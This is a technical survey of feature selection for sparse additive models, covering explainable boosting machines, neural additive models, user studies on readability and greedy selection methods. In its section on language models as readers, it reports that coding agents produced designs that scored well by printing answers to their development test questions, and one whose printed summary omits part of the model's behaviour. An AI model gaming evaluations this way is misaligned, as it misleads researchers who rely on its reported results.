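# Feature Selection for Sparse Interpretable Additive Models

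## Additive models and what selecting a feature means

A generalized additive model, or GAM, predicts an outcome by adding up separate contributions, one for each feature. A feature is any recorded input, such as a patient's age or a borrower's income. Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani developed these models in the 1980s to loosen the constraints of linear regression. A linear model multiplies each feature by a fixed number, so every effect is a straight line, whereas an additive model allows curves. Since no contribution depends on any other feature, a reader can plot each curve by itself, and the plots together with one constant are the entire model. Feature selection means choosing which features have a curve in the model.

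The usual formula is

g(E[y]) = b + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2) + … + f_p(x_p) = b + Σ f_j(x_j)

Here y is the outcome, and E[y] is its expected value, the average outcome among cases with the same feature values. The values of the p features are x_1 to x_p. Each f_j is a shape function, a curve that turns the value of feature j into a contribution, and b is the intercept, a constant. The link function is g. For an outcome such as a price, g usually leaves E[y] unchanged. For a yes-or-no outcome, E[y] is a probability q, which must lie between 0 and 1, but the sum of the intercept and contributions can be any number. So g converts the probability into log-odds, log(q / (1 − q)), and predicting the probability means reversing this conversion.

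Take an invented model of whether a discharged patient will be back in hospital within a month. Its intercept is −2.0, and it has three shape functions, each a simple staircase:

| Feature | Low range | Middle range | High range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | under 50: −0.5 | 50 to 69: 0.0 | 70 and over: +0.6 |
| Systolic blood pressure | under 110: +0.3 | 110 to 139: −0.1 | 140 and over: +0.2 |
| Admissions in the past year | none: −0.4 | one or two: +0.3 | three or more: +0.9 |

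For a 72-year-old patient with a blood pressure of 118 and three earlier admissions, the sum is −2.0 + 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.9 = −0.6. The probability is 1 / (1 + e^0.6), or about 35%. Without the contribution from earlier admissions, the sum would be −1.5 and the probability 18%. The contributions add up in log-odds, not in percentage points, so the same +0.9 would raise a probability of 88% only to 95%.

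Adding 5 to a curve and subtracting 5 from the intercept changes no predictions, so the curve's height is arbitrary until a convention fixes it. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) uses the common convention that each curve averages zero over the training data and the intercept carries the overall level. A feature with no effect then has a curve that is zero everywhere, and deleting a curve does not shift the predictions up or down on average. Individual predictions may still get worse, and the remaining curves usually need refitting because they were fitted together with the deleted one.

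### From a curve to a group of coefficients

A computer stores each curve as a list of numbers. In the staircase version, which Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, write out in full, the analyst cuts the range of a feature into bins and gives each bin one coefficient:

f_j(x_j) = Σ_k β_jk · 1[x_j lies in bin k]

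The indicator 1[…] equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise, so exactly one coefficient counts for any given case. InterpretML's *EBM Internals*, a tutorial for a Python package, gives a small example with two features, a country and a number. The intercept is 450, Fiji adds 84.55, and the number 8.0, which falls in the bin between 7.5 and 8.5, adds 15.45, for a prediction of 550.

Smooth curves work in much the same way. The analyst chooses a set of fixed, overlapping bumps or other simple functions B_jk, called basis functions, and the curve is their weighted sum, f_j(x_j) = Σ_k β_jk B_jk(x_j). *Genetic Generalized Additive Models* (2026) explains that the number of basis functions and the strength of a penalty on their coefficients control how much the curve can bend.

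Either way, each feature has a group of several coefficients. Setting one coefficient to zero only sets the staircase to zero over one bin, and the feature stays in the model. Removing the feature requires setting every coefficient in its group to zero. In the hospital model, dropping blood pressure means replacing +0.3, −0.1 and +0.2 with zeros. Hazimeh, Mazumder and Radchenko (2021), in *Grouped Variable Selection with Discrete Optimization*, treat additive models this way, with one group for each curve. The features whose groups are not zero make up the support of the model.

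### Splines, boosted trees and small networks

Three families of additive model dominate the work on selection, and they differ in how they draw the curve.

The oldest approach uses splines, which are smooth curves made of short polynomial pieces. A smoothness penalty discourages bending. It is typically λs times the squared second derivative of the curve, integrated over its range. Splines fit gradual effects well but sudden ones badly. *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from intensive-care records. Healthier patients often had no measurement of how well their lungs took up oxygen, and a routine cleaning step had filled the gaps with the average, 332. A tree-based model showed a sharp drop in the risk of death at exactly 332. The spline could not follow the drop, and its curve was distorted between 300 and 600.

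The tree-based model in that comparison was an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which *InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019) released as open-source software from Microsoft. Fitting starts with a flat curve for each feature. The algorithm takes one feature, fits a very small decision tree on it to the model's remaining errors, and adds a small fraction of the result to that feature's curve. It does this for each feature in turn and repeats the cycle thousands of times. Each tree splits its feature's range at only one or two points, so the finished curve is a step function, which the software stores as a lookup table. In biology, *SeqMaestro* (2026) uses an EBM to score nucleotide sequences from ten features, with no terms for pairs of features, so ten curves show the whole model.

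A neural additive model (NAM) has a small neural network for each feature, and all the networks are trained together. One of the two designs that Agarwal and colleagues tried has three hidden layers of 64, 64 and 32 units, or about 6,400 parameters per feature. On a dataset of California house prices, they measured a root-mean-squared error of 0.728 for linear regression, 0.562 for the NAM and 0.557 for an EBM. The NAM and the EBM each had an error more than a fifth lower than linear regression, but an ordinary deep network, which can combine features freely, reached 0.492.

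Those figures date from 2020, and later work has found weaknesses in the early NAMs. Van Ness and Udell (2025), in *dnamite*, report that many NAM designs produce curves that are too smooth; their package bins each feature before passing it to a network. Kishimoto, Yamanishi and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Additive and Basis Models with Feature Selection and Interactions*, found that training slowed beyond about a thousand features, because a plain NAM needs a network for each feature.

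### Why ordinary fitting keeps every feature

Left to their defaults, all three families produce dense models, meaning models that use all or most of the available features.

EBMs use every feature because they fit each one in turn, and almost any feature can explain a little of the remaining error, if only by chance. Dahlmann, Greenwell and Dhoble (2023) point out in *Explainable Boosting Machines with Sparsity* that 300 features therefore yield at least 300 terms. In their example, an EBM fitted to 1,822 records of patients with the nerve disease ALS had 379 terms, one for each of the 369 features and ten for pairs of features. Chang and colleagues built a variant that always grows the next tree on the most informative feature, and it concentrated its weight on far fewer features.

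The standard software has since moved partly in that direction. According to InterpretML's *ExplainableBoostingRegressor*, the package's reference page, the default has not been a pure rotation since February 2024. In GitHub's *Some hyperparameter questions* thread, a developer of the package explains that pure rotation tended to overfit some features and underfit others. The current setting takes ten steps on the most promising features for each step of the rotation, which should leave the weak curves flatter. It still doesn't penalize keeping a feature, and Van Ness and Udell list the package as able to select only interactions.

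Splines stay dense for a different reason. The smoothness penalty applies only to curvature, so however large λs becomes, it can reduce a curve to a sloping straight line but cannot shrink that line to zero. Simon Wood warns in *Generalized Additive Model Selection*, his R Project help page for the spline package mgcv, that ordinary smoothness selection "will not usually remove a smooth from a model". A second penalty, on the straight-line part, makes removal possible. Marra and Wood's *Practical variable selection for generalized additive models* proposed shrinkage methods of this kind in 2011, and mgcv offers one as an option. Van Ness and Udell's table marks mgcv as having no feature selection, which is accurate for its default behaviour but not for the package as a whole.

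Even a penalty that covers the whole curve may fail to remove it. A ridge penalty, which is proportional to the square of each coefficient, shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero. Suppose the data alone would give a coefficient the value z, and the fit minimizes (z − β)² + λβ². The solution is β = z / (1 + λ). With z = 0.8, the coefficient falls to 0.08 at λ = 9 and to 0.008 at λ = 99, but no finite λ takes it to zero. As the coefficient approaches zero, shrinking it further reduces the penalty by less and less. NAMs have the same problem. Weight decay is a ridge penalty on the networks' weights, and the output penalty that Agarwal and colleagues add is the average square of the curves' values. Their feature dropout switches off whole curves at random, but only during training.

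Fitting the dense model and dropping the small curves sometimes works, but it can discard important information. If a dataset records the same blood test twice under different names, a ridge penalty splits the effect evenly between the two copies, so each curve looks half as important as the test is. A cut-off that removes one copy then removes both, and the model loses the test entirely. How useful a feature is depends on which others are in the model, so features need to be chosen as a set rather than taken from the top of a ranking.

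### The subset problem

There are two ways to state that choice. Write Loss for the prediction error on the training data plus any smoothness penalty, and |S| for the number of features in the support. The first form sets a limit:

minimize Loss subject to |S| ≤ k

The second sets a price, the same for every feature whatever the size of its curve:

minimize Loss + λ0 · |S|

Kishimoto and colleagues fix the number of curves before training, while Hazimeh and colleagues mostly add a penalty λ0 to the loss for each selected feature. Any model that is optimal for a given penalty is also the best model of its size, but the best model of a given size may not be optimal for any penalty. Suppose the lowest achievable loss is 100 with no features, 90 with one and 60 with two, because two of the features help mainly as a pair. One feature gives a lower penalized loss than none only if λ0 is below 10,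 and a lower penalized loss than two only if λ0 is above 30, so no penalty selects the one-feature model. An analyst who wants exactly k curves may therefore have to set k directly.

Both forms are hard to solve because there are so many candidate subsets. Forty features contain 76,904,685 different subsets of eight, and trying them all at one second per fit would take almost two and a half years. The 369 features of the ALS data contain about 7.9 quadrillion subsets of eight. Hazimeh and colleagues note that the problem with a penalty for each selected group is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in a time that grows only moderately with its size. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, however. Some algorithms can discard most subsets without fitting them, and many practical methods settle for a good subset without proving that it is the best.

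Analysts cannot choose k from the training data alone, because the best model with eight features never fits those data worse than the best with seven, since the eighth curve could always stay flat. They therefore split the data into three sets. They fit the curves on the training set, then compare the candidate models and choose k or λ0 on a validation set held out from fitting. They use the test set only once, at the end, to estimate the error of the chosen model. Chang and colleagues split each of their ten datasets into 70, 15 and 15 per cent, and repeated the procedure five times to see how much the results varied.

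The third portion is needed because data used to choose a model no longer give an unbiased estimate of its error. If 100 models are equally good and their validation errors differ only by independent noise, the lowest error will on average be about two and a half standard deviations below the true level, so the chosen model looks better than it is. Searching thousands of subsets can add to this bias, and selecting features on the full dataset before splitting it biases the test error too. Published work may label these sets differently. Dahlmann and colleagues use what they call test data to select the penalty strength, so it serves as validation data. They recommend a further holdout set for the final check, but as an optional step.

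### What "sparse" can mean

"Sparse" has at least three meanings in this literature. In the two formulas above, it means that the model uses few features, which Chang and colleagues call "feature sparsity."

Others count terms. A model may contain interactions, which are terms that depend on two features jointly. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) describes an incentive to limit the number of interactions because they are harder to interpret. The number of terms can differ from the number of features. Dahlmann and colleagues pruned their ALS model to 19 terms, nine for single features and ten for pairs, which together involve 20 features.

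Zhong and colleagues count steps, the places where a feature's curve changes height, and penalise the total across all curves. By that measure, a model with thirty features and one step in each is sparser than a model with one feature and a hundred steps. A hundred steps is not unusual, since InterpretML allows up to 1,024 bins per feature by default. Their "support set" is therefore a set of bins, with neighbours of equal height merged, and not a set of features. The penalty can still remove a feature as a by-product, because a curve with no steps left is flat, and a flat curve that averages zero is zero everywhere.

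## How many curves a person can use

The usual reason for limiting the number of curves is that people have to read them. Whether a shorter model is easier to use depends on the task. A loan officer may want to work out what score the model will give an applicant. A doctor needs to notice when a prediction is badly wrong for a particular patient. Someone refused a loan may ask what would have changed the outcome, and an engineer may look for errors in the data behind the model. Using fewer features has clearly improved accuracy only on the first of these tasks, working out the model's score.

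### Predicting the model's output

The most detailed evidence comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people, preregistering their hypotheses before collecting any data. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear regression, the simplest kind of additive model, which uses a straight line for each feature.

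The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and the screen either showed or hid its coefficients. The fifth had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded prediction for nearly all the apartments, so differences in behaviour between the four groups had to come from how the screen presented the model.

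After ten practice apartments, participants went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw the actual prediction and then estimated the price themselves. People who could see the two-feature model guessed its predictions more accurately than the other groups. They only had to add $350,000 per bathroom, $1,000 per square foot and a constant. In a pilot for a later experiment, people with this model gave estimates close to its prediction before they had seen it, probably because they remembered the two coefficients from earlier apartments.

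In an analysis that the researchers had not planned in advance, people who saw all eight coefficients guessed the model's predictions worst, even compared with people who saw none. Part of the difficulty may be arithmetic. If a reader makes an independent error of similar size on each term, the error in the total grows with the square root of the number of terms, so it is twice as large for eight terms as for two. That cannot explain why people did worse with eight coefficients than with none. Some may have given up on the sum, and the numbers may have distracted them from the pattern in the practice examples. Curves could make the task harder, because the reader has to find the right height on each plot before adding, but these experiments used only straight lines.

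### Catching large mistakes

Understanding the model better did not lead people to use it better. On the ten ordinary apartments, the group with the visible two-feature model stayed no closer to the predictions than the group with the hidden eight-feature model. Staying closer would have improved their estimates, since the model was more accurate than the people adjusting its predictions. In the first experiment, the group with the visible two-feature model reported a quarter of a point more confidence in the predictions on a five-point scale, but there was no significant difference in the second experiment.

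The researchers used the last two apartments, a real one-bedroom with two bathrooms and an invented one-bedroom with three, to test whether people would notice a large error. Neither model accounted for the number of bathrooms relative to bedrooms, so both overpriced small apartments with many bathrooms. In the invented apartment, the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the prediction. People who saw the coefficients corrected this inflated prediction less than people who did not, even though seeing the price per bathroom should have made the error easier to spot. For the real apartment, people with no model gave better estimates than people who had one.

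| Experiment | People | What changed | Did seeing the coefficients make the mistake harder to correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes, for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten, close to the US median | Yes, for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before seeing the model | No difference found |
| 4 | 800 | Half saw a warning about unusual apartments | Yes without the warning; no difference found with it |

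Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two causes. One is overload, in which people who are busy with coefficients look less closely at the apartment. The other is anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number already in view. In the first two experiments, participants could still see their guess of the model's prediction while they set their own price. People with a visible model had often guessed its inflated prediction correctly. People with a hidden model tended to assume it would account for the odd layout, so they guessed too low, which moved their own estimates in the right direction.

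The fourth experiment removed that anchor by dropping the guessing step, but people who could see the model were still at a disadvantage. A message in red pointing out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms then eliminated the disadvantage. This suggests that overload was the main cause, although nobody measured attention directly.

The number of features had no strong effect on catching mistakes in the first three experiments, so the researchers used only the two-feature model in the fourth. Seeing even two coefficients made people worse at catching mistakes, so choosing a smaller model would not have prevented the problem. The researchers suggest instead warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own estimates first, and hiding the model's details until users ask for them.

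The participants were members of the public using one linear model. Specialists reading curves from their own field might do better. People with the two-feature model also knew six facts that it did not use, which may have made it look crude.

### Choosing between models

A large experiment with a different task found no benefit from showing fewer features. In *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020) showed 796 people pairs of models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings and asked which would be more accurate in practice. One model was trained on listings in New York and the other on listings in Los Angeles. The test listings were all in New York, so the New York model was the right choice. Participants saw a bar chart of each model's most important features, with between one and 19 bars. Each added feature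 changed the log-odds of choosing correctly by an estimated 0.02 (95% interval −0.03 to 0.06).

The two results may differ so much because the tasks were different. A reader predicting a model's output has to include every term and can make a mistake on each one, while a reader choosing between two models may need only a general impression, which the longest bars can give. The experiment also changed only how many features the chart displayed, whereas feature selection changes the model itself.

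The task may also have been too hard for any chart to help much. Some participants saw bars of random length as a placebo, and they chose correctly 54.8% of the time. With real charts, participants chose correctly between 50.9% and 61.6% of the time, depending on the method that produced the charts. If the bars carried little information about accuracy, their number would hardly matter, so the null result doesn't contradict the finding that people simulate small models better. Dinu and colleagues accept that finding in its own setting, but question whether being able to simulate a model is a good measure of how useful an explanation is.

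People may also want more detail than designers assume. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, asked 216 people in one study and 960 in another to choose between explanations of advertising or loan decisions. Respondents preferred explanations with six features to those with three in every setting except the refusal of a small loan, where the difference was not significant. But they were judging what a hypothetical customer would prefer, and the researchers did not test whether anyone understood the longer explanations better.

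### Comparing cases and finding errors in the data

A reader needs only one curve to see how changing a single feature affects an additive model's sum, however many curves the model has. In the hospital model above, going from three or more earlier admissions to none lowers the sum by 1.3 for every patient. Converting that into a change in probability requires the patient's whole sum. For the 72-year-old patient, the risk falls from 35% to 13%. Comparing two patients takes one subtraction for each feature on which they differ, so a shorter model saves work.

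In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) asked people what-if questions about sets of written rules. They recruited 900 people and analysed the 367 who met their criteria, chiefly passing a set of practice questions. The rules described the food preferences and medicines of imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. What-if questions generally took longer than questions about what the rules would recommend, and people got fewer of them right. Each extra line of rules added about one second to the response time, while each newly defined concept added about six. Neither had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed. If the same holds for curves, a plot that introduces an unfamiliar idea may slow the reader more than several familiar plots would.

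The type of plot also matters. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces CALMs, models that can give one feature several curves, each for a different situation. For example, a model of bicycle rentals has one curve for the hour of the day on working days and another for days off. The usual alternative is a main curve plus heatmaps for pairs of features. In the paper's user study, 25 people answered questions about the effect of the hour and got 54% right with the CALM curves and 34% with the heatmaps.

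That gap was measured with only two questions for each type of plot, and most of it comes from one of them. Everyone also saw the CALM curves first, after a warm-up that covered only those plots. This order may have hurt performance on the heatmaps through fatigue or improved it through practice. Since both displays described the same feature, the study provides no evidence about how many features a model should have. But even with the better display, people got almost half the answers wrong, which shows that a plot can be hard to read on its own.

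When the aim is to find errors in the data, using few features can be a disadvantage, because a faulty feature's curve can reveal the fault only if that feature is in the model. The curve must also be flexible enough to show the fault. In the intensive-care example above, a smoother curve would have been easier to read but would have hidden the sharp drop that revealed the filled-in measurements.

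None of these user studies measured how well people find such errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues do report that they designed their unusual apartments by reading their own model, whose large coefficient for bathrooms showed where it would fail. Seeing the same coefficient did not help participants notice the weakness in a particular apartment. Unlike the researchers, who were looking for faults and had time to do so, participants were trying to price one apartment after another.

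### Jagged curves and straight ones

Counting features treats every curve as equally hard to read. Abdul, von der Weth and colleagues (2020), in *COGAM*, count pieces of curves instead. Research on how people read graphs suggests that they divide a line into rising and falling stretches, or visual chunks. A curve with three turning points, for example, has four chunks. COGAM shows some straight-line effects as lines and others as markers on a bar-like chart, and gives each kind its own weight. The total is

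cognitive load ∝ Σ (turning points + 1) + α · (number of straight lines) + β · (number of bars)

where the sum covers only the nonlinear curves. The researchers estimated α and β from the time people needed to read and memorise the charts.

By this measure, a model with fewer features can be harder to read. Two curves with six turning points each contain 14 chunks, while eight straight lines count as 8α. The two-feature model has the higher load when α is below 1.75.

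COGAM uses this count to simplify an additive model. It can smooth a curve by raising λs, replace it with a straight line, or remove the feature. A greedy search, which takes the best available step each time, selects which curves to straighten or remove while limiting the loss of accuracy. The result lies between a full additive model and a sparse linear one. Abdul and colleagues compared the three in a study with 398 people and report that COGAM can reduce the load without reducing accuracy, or raise accuracy without adding to the load. The study also measured how well people remembered the explanations and applied them to new cases, according to *Human-centred explainable AI*, a summary from NUS Computing, at the researchers' university.

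Kruschel, Bohlen and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Visual Properties of GAM Shape Plots*, tested what makes an individual curve feel difficult. They fitted three kinds of additive model to 20 datasets and selected 144 of the resulting plots. After passing a test of graph reading, 57 people rated the mental effort that the plots required on a scale from 1 to 9. The best predictor was the number of kinks, meaning local peaks and troughs. On a logarithmic scale, it accounted for 86.4% of the variation in the average ratings. The number of visual chunks did almost as well, at 85.7%. The fitted formula is

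perceived load = 1.724 + 1.377 · ln(1 + number of kinks)

A curve with no kinks gets a rating of 1.7. In one example, different types of model drew the same feature with 4, 6 and 50 kinks, for ratings of 3.9, 4.4 and 7.1. So the choice of model can change how much effort a plot takes to read, even when the features stay the same.

The first kink adds almost a full point to the rating, but the twelfth adds only about 0.11. COGAM's formula does not level off in this way. It counts 51 chunks in the 50-kink curve and seven in the six-kink curve, more than seven times as many, while the predicted rating is 1.6 times as high. The two formulas therefore disagree about how many straight lines take as much effort to read as one very jagged curve. The ratings are not enough to decide between them, because people judged plots one at a time, without labels or any real decision to make. People also reported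 how much effort they felt, although a preliminary analysis found that more people misread values on plots with higher predicted ratings.

Kinks also differ from the steps that Zhong and colleagues count. A staircase that rises in a hundred steps and never falls has no kinks, so the formula gives it the same value as a straight line. The two may be equally easy to read for someone who wants only the general trend, but someone who needs exact values has a hundred levels to tell apart. An analyst can make a model easier to read by removing features with λ0 and, separately, by smoothing curves with λs.

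### Language models as readers

The reader of a model may now be another program. *AGENTIC-IMODELS* (Singh, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models could answer questions about a fitted model from its printed text alone, including what it predicts for a given case, which feature matters most and what input would produce a given output. Given the printed text of an EBM, the language model answered 49% of the questions correctly.

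The researchers then had coding agents, which are language models that write and run programs, design new kinds of model intended to be both accurate and readable. One new design that predicted well reached 69%, and the most readable reached 78%. Many of the successful designs cap the length of the printed text, whereas an EBM's text grows with the data. The 69% design prints a single coefficient where a straight line fits a curve well and a short table where it does not. This is similar to COGAM's approach.

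Some of the agents' designs scored well by printing answers to the test questions they had been developed on, and their scores fell on 157 questions that the researchers had held back. A subtler problem is that another design prints a simplified slope but makes its predictions with a more detailed curve, so its text is easy to read partly because it leaves out some of what the model does.

Most of the tests used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. Scores from the newer GPT-5.4 correlated at 0.83 with the original ones, so the ranking of designs was similar, but this doesn't show whether the newer model handled long printouts better in general. Singh and colleagues say it is unclear how well their score measures readability for people. A person can see the shape of a plotted curve at a glance, while these language models had to work from text.

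### Seven items in working memory

Arguments for short models often cite the psychologist George Miller, who estimated in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory. Lage et al. and Ramon et al. both use this figure when they discuss how long an explanation should be. Nelson Cowan reviewed the evidence in 2001 and lowered the estimate to about four, as Nielsen notes in *Cognitive Load Is a Budget, Not an Enemy*.

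The experiments do not show a limit at either number. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared two features with eight, so the difficulty could begin anywhere in between. Dinu and colleagues found no overall trend between one feature and 19. Lage and colleagues tested rule sets of two, five or ten lines and found that length had no significant effect on accuracy. Ramon and colleagues' respondents preferred six features to three, although six is more than Cowan's limit.

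Readers rarely have to hold a whole additive model in mind. With the plots in front of them, they can add the contribution from one curve at a time and remember only the running total. More curves take more time and create more chances for error, but the amount to remember at any moment stays about the same.

It is also unclear what should count as an item. Miller's items are chunks, and their size depends on what a person already knows. Lage and colleagues give the example of the letters CIAFBINSA, which are easier to remember as the names of three American agencies. Similarly, a doctor may remember "risk rises steadily with age" as one item, while a curve with 50 kinks would take up far more than one, even though each counts as one feature toward a limit of seven.

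Memory matters more when people have to use a model without looking at it, as a health worker might when scoring patients away from a screen. A handful of simple terms is a sensible starting point for such a model. People can hold only so much in mind at once, but they can learn more over time. Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) argue in *Incremental XAI* that very short explanations can misrepresent a complicated model, and propose teaching it in stages. In their example, a user first learns that each bathroom adds $17,000 to the price of a typical house, and later that it adds another $51,000 in a large one.

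## Greedy selection: adding and removing features one at a time

An analyst who wants a model with eight curves must choose eight features, and with 40 candidates there are too many subsets to try them all. Greedy methods need only a few hundred fits, because they change the model one feature at a time and always make the change that helps most at that moment. However, a feature that looks like the best choice early on can turn out to be unnecessary later, and the simplest greedy methods cannot remove it.

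### Forward selection

Forward selection starts with an empty model and adds features. In 2009, Liu and Chen, in *Nonparametric Greedy Algorithms for the Sparse Learning Problem*, set out a version for additive models:

1. Predict the average outcome for every case. The residuals, which are the outcomes minus the predictions, are what the model has yet to explain.
2. For each feature outside the model, fit a smooth curve to the residuals.
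3. Add the feature whose curve follows the residuals most closely.
4. Refit all the curves in the model together and compute new residuals.
5. If the mean squared residual has fallen by no more than a chosen threshold, drop the new feature and stop. Otherwise return to step 2.

The joint refit matters because features can be correlated. If income is added before education, its curve includes part of education's effect, and the refit should remove that part once education is added.

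The textbook version for linear regression is more thorough because it refits the whole model with each candidate in turn, then keeps the one that gives the lowest error. With 40 features, the first step takes 40 fits and the second takes 39, for a total of 292 fits to select eight features or 820 to add all 40. Liu and Chen's version also fits 292 curves to select eight features, but only eight joint models. This takes less computation, but it can undervalue a candidate that overlaps with features already in the model, since the other curves do not adjust until after the choice.

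The threshold in step 5 determines how many features the model includes. Liu and Chen recommend choosing it by cross-validation, which means fitting the model several times, each time leaving out a different part of the data and measuring the error on that part. Many older programs use an information criterion instead. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) is the deviance, a measure of misfit equal to minus twice the log-likelihood, plus 2 for every parameter. The search stops when adding another feature would not lower the AIC.

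A penalty of 2 per coefficient is reasonable for a feature chosen in advance, but forward selection picks the best of many candidates. In a large sample, a useless feature with one coefficient lowers the deviance by more than 2 about 16% of the time. Among 40 independent useless features, at least one will do so 99.9% of the time, so the search will almost always add a useless feature.

This choice of stopping rule explains a disagreement between two simulation studies. Bertsimas, King and Mazumder reported in 2016 that forward selection predicted much worse than best subset selection, which looks for the subset of each size with the lowest training error. In *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso* (2017), Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani extended the simulations and found the two methods about equally accurate. The earlier study used AIC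 to stop forward selection, whereas Hastie and colleagues chose the size of every model using separate validation data. They gave the best-subset solver only three minutes for each model size, which may have worsened its results on the largest problems.

### Backward elimination

Backward elimination fits a model with all the features, removes the feature whose removal raises the error least, refits and repeats. Going from 40 features to eight takes one fit of the full model plus 40 + 39 + … + 9 trial fits, 785 in all. Most of these fits involve far more curves than those in forward selection.

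For least squares, a formula makes the trial fits unnecessary. Ament and Gomes (2021), in *On the Optimality of Backward Regression*, use the fact that removing feature j from a linear model raises the sum of squared errors by exactly

β_j² / v_j

where β_j is the feature's coefficient, v_j is the j-th diagonal entry of (XᵀX)⁻¹, and X is the table of feature values. One fit therefore gives the cost of every possible removal, and the whole search takes 33 fits. If the other features can almost reproduce feature j, then v_j is large and the feature is cheap to remove even when its coefficient is large. The formula extends to a whole curve, with a block of the same matrix in place of v_j.

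Backward elimination needs more cases than coefficients. Zhang explained why in *Adaptive Forward-Backward Greedy Algorithm for Sparse Learning with Linear Models* (2008). When there are more features than cases, the full model fits the training data perfectly and still does after any one feature is removed, so training error can't be used to choose which feature to remove. Additive models have this problem with fewer features than linear models do, because each curve has several coefficients. In the ALS data described above, 369 features with five coefficients each would need 1,845 coefficients, but there are 1,822 patients.

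### A feature that stands in for two others

Suppose the outcome is y = x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 are independent and each has variance 1. They might be the earnings of two partners, with y as the household's total. A third feature, x3, estimates that total roughly by adding noise with variance 0.5 to x1 + x2. R² is the share of y's variance that a model explains.

| Features in the model | R² |
|---|---|
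| x1 or x2 | 0.50 |
| x3 | 0.80 |
| x3 with x1 or x2 | 0.83 |
| x1 and x2 | 1.00 |
| x1, x2 and x3 | 1.00 |

For a single feature, R² is the squared covariance with y divided by the product of the two variances. That gives 2² / (2 × 2.5) = 0.80 for x3 and 1² / (2 × 1) = 0.50 for x1, so forward selection takes x3 first. Suppose it then adds x1, which ties with x2. x1 explains half the variance of y, and x2 accounts for the other half. Once x1 is known, x3 amounts to x2 plus noise. This sum has variance 1.5, so x3 explains 1/1.5, or two-thirds, of the variance of x2. The R² for x1 and x3 together is therefore 0.50 + 0.33 = 0.83. An analyst who wants two features gets this pair, although x1 and x2 would have predicted y perfectly.

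A third forward step followed by a backward step corrects the mistake. Adding x2 brings R² to 1, and the refitted coefficients are 1 for x1, 1 for x2 and 0 for x3. Removing x3 then leaves R² unchanged, while removing x1 or x2 would lower it by 0.17. Backward elimination starts with all three features, so it finds the right pair in its first step.

Zhang used a similar example to motivate FoBa, a method that combines the two directions. After a forward step, FoBa removes a feature if this raises the loss by no more than half the amount the forward step lowered it, so the search cannot undo all its progress. In the example, the second step lowers the loss by 0.033 and the least harmful removal would raise it by the same amount, so both features stay. The third step lowers the loss by 0.17, and FoBa then removes x3. Zhang also compared the methods on simulated data with 100 cases and 500 moderately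 correlated features, of which five mattered. When each method chose five features, FoBa got 0.76 of them wrong on average and forward selection got 1.8 wrong.

The repair can fail in several ways, such as when the search stops too soon. A rule that requires each step to add at least 0.05 to R² would stop with x3 alone, because the second step adds only 0.033, even though the third would add five times as much.

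A second stand-in causes more trouble. Let x4 be another estimate of the same total, with independent noise of variance 0.5. Forward selection takes x3 and then x4, since averaging the two estimates reduces the noise and gives an R² of 0.89. Adding x1 raises this only to 0.90. Removing x1 then lowers R² the least, so a method that adds one feature and then removes one returns to x3 and x4. Adding both x1 and x2 before removing anything would solve the problem. Ament and Gomes propose stepwise regression with replacement, which can add and remove several features in each round. On simulated linear problems, it recovered the true features more often with larger rounds than with single exchanges. Swap search, covered in the section on group ℓ0 penalties, exchanges a selected feature directly for one outside the model.

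Forward selection sometimes stops before adding any features, which leaves nothing to repair. If y = x1 − x2 and the two features have a correlation of 0.98, each explains 1% of the variance by itself, but together they explain all of it. A search that requires a gain of more than 1% stops with an empty model.

Liu and Chen tried adding backward steps to their method and found that removals were rare and hardly changed the results. They contrast this with linear models, where backward steps can be crucial. But in their simulations every pair of features had the same correlation, and no irrelevant feature was a noisy sum of relevant ones, so this is weak evidence that stand-ins like x3 aren't a problem for additive models.

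### What theory guarantees

Forward selection can choose the wrong features and still predict fairly well. Das and Kempe (2011), in *Submodular meets Spectral*, put a lower limit on how well. Their guarantee depends on the submodularity ratio γ, which compares the gains in R² from adding features separately with the gain from adding them together:

γ = minimum of (sum of the separate gains) / (joint gain)

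The minimum is taken over every group of up to k features, added to any subset of the features that forward selection chose. Near-copies don't lower the ratio, because their separate gains sum to more than their joint gain. The ratio falls when features help mainly in combination.

At any step, some features of the best subset of size k are missing from the model. Adding them all would close the gap between the current R² and the best one. Their separate gains sum to at least γ times the gap, so the most useful of them closes at least a fraction γ/k of it, and forward selection always takes a feature at least as good. After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − γ/k)^k of the best R², which is less than e^(−γ). Therefore

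R² of forward selection ≥ (1 − e^(−γ)) × best R² with k features

With γ = 1, greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best R². In the three-feature example, x1 and x2 each add 0.033 to the R² of a model that contains x3, but together they add 0.20. So γ is 1/3 and the guarantee is 28%, while greedy selection actually reaches 83%. For y = x1 − x2 with a correlation of 0.98, γ is 0.02 and the guarantee is 2%.

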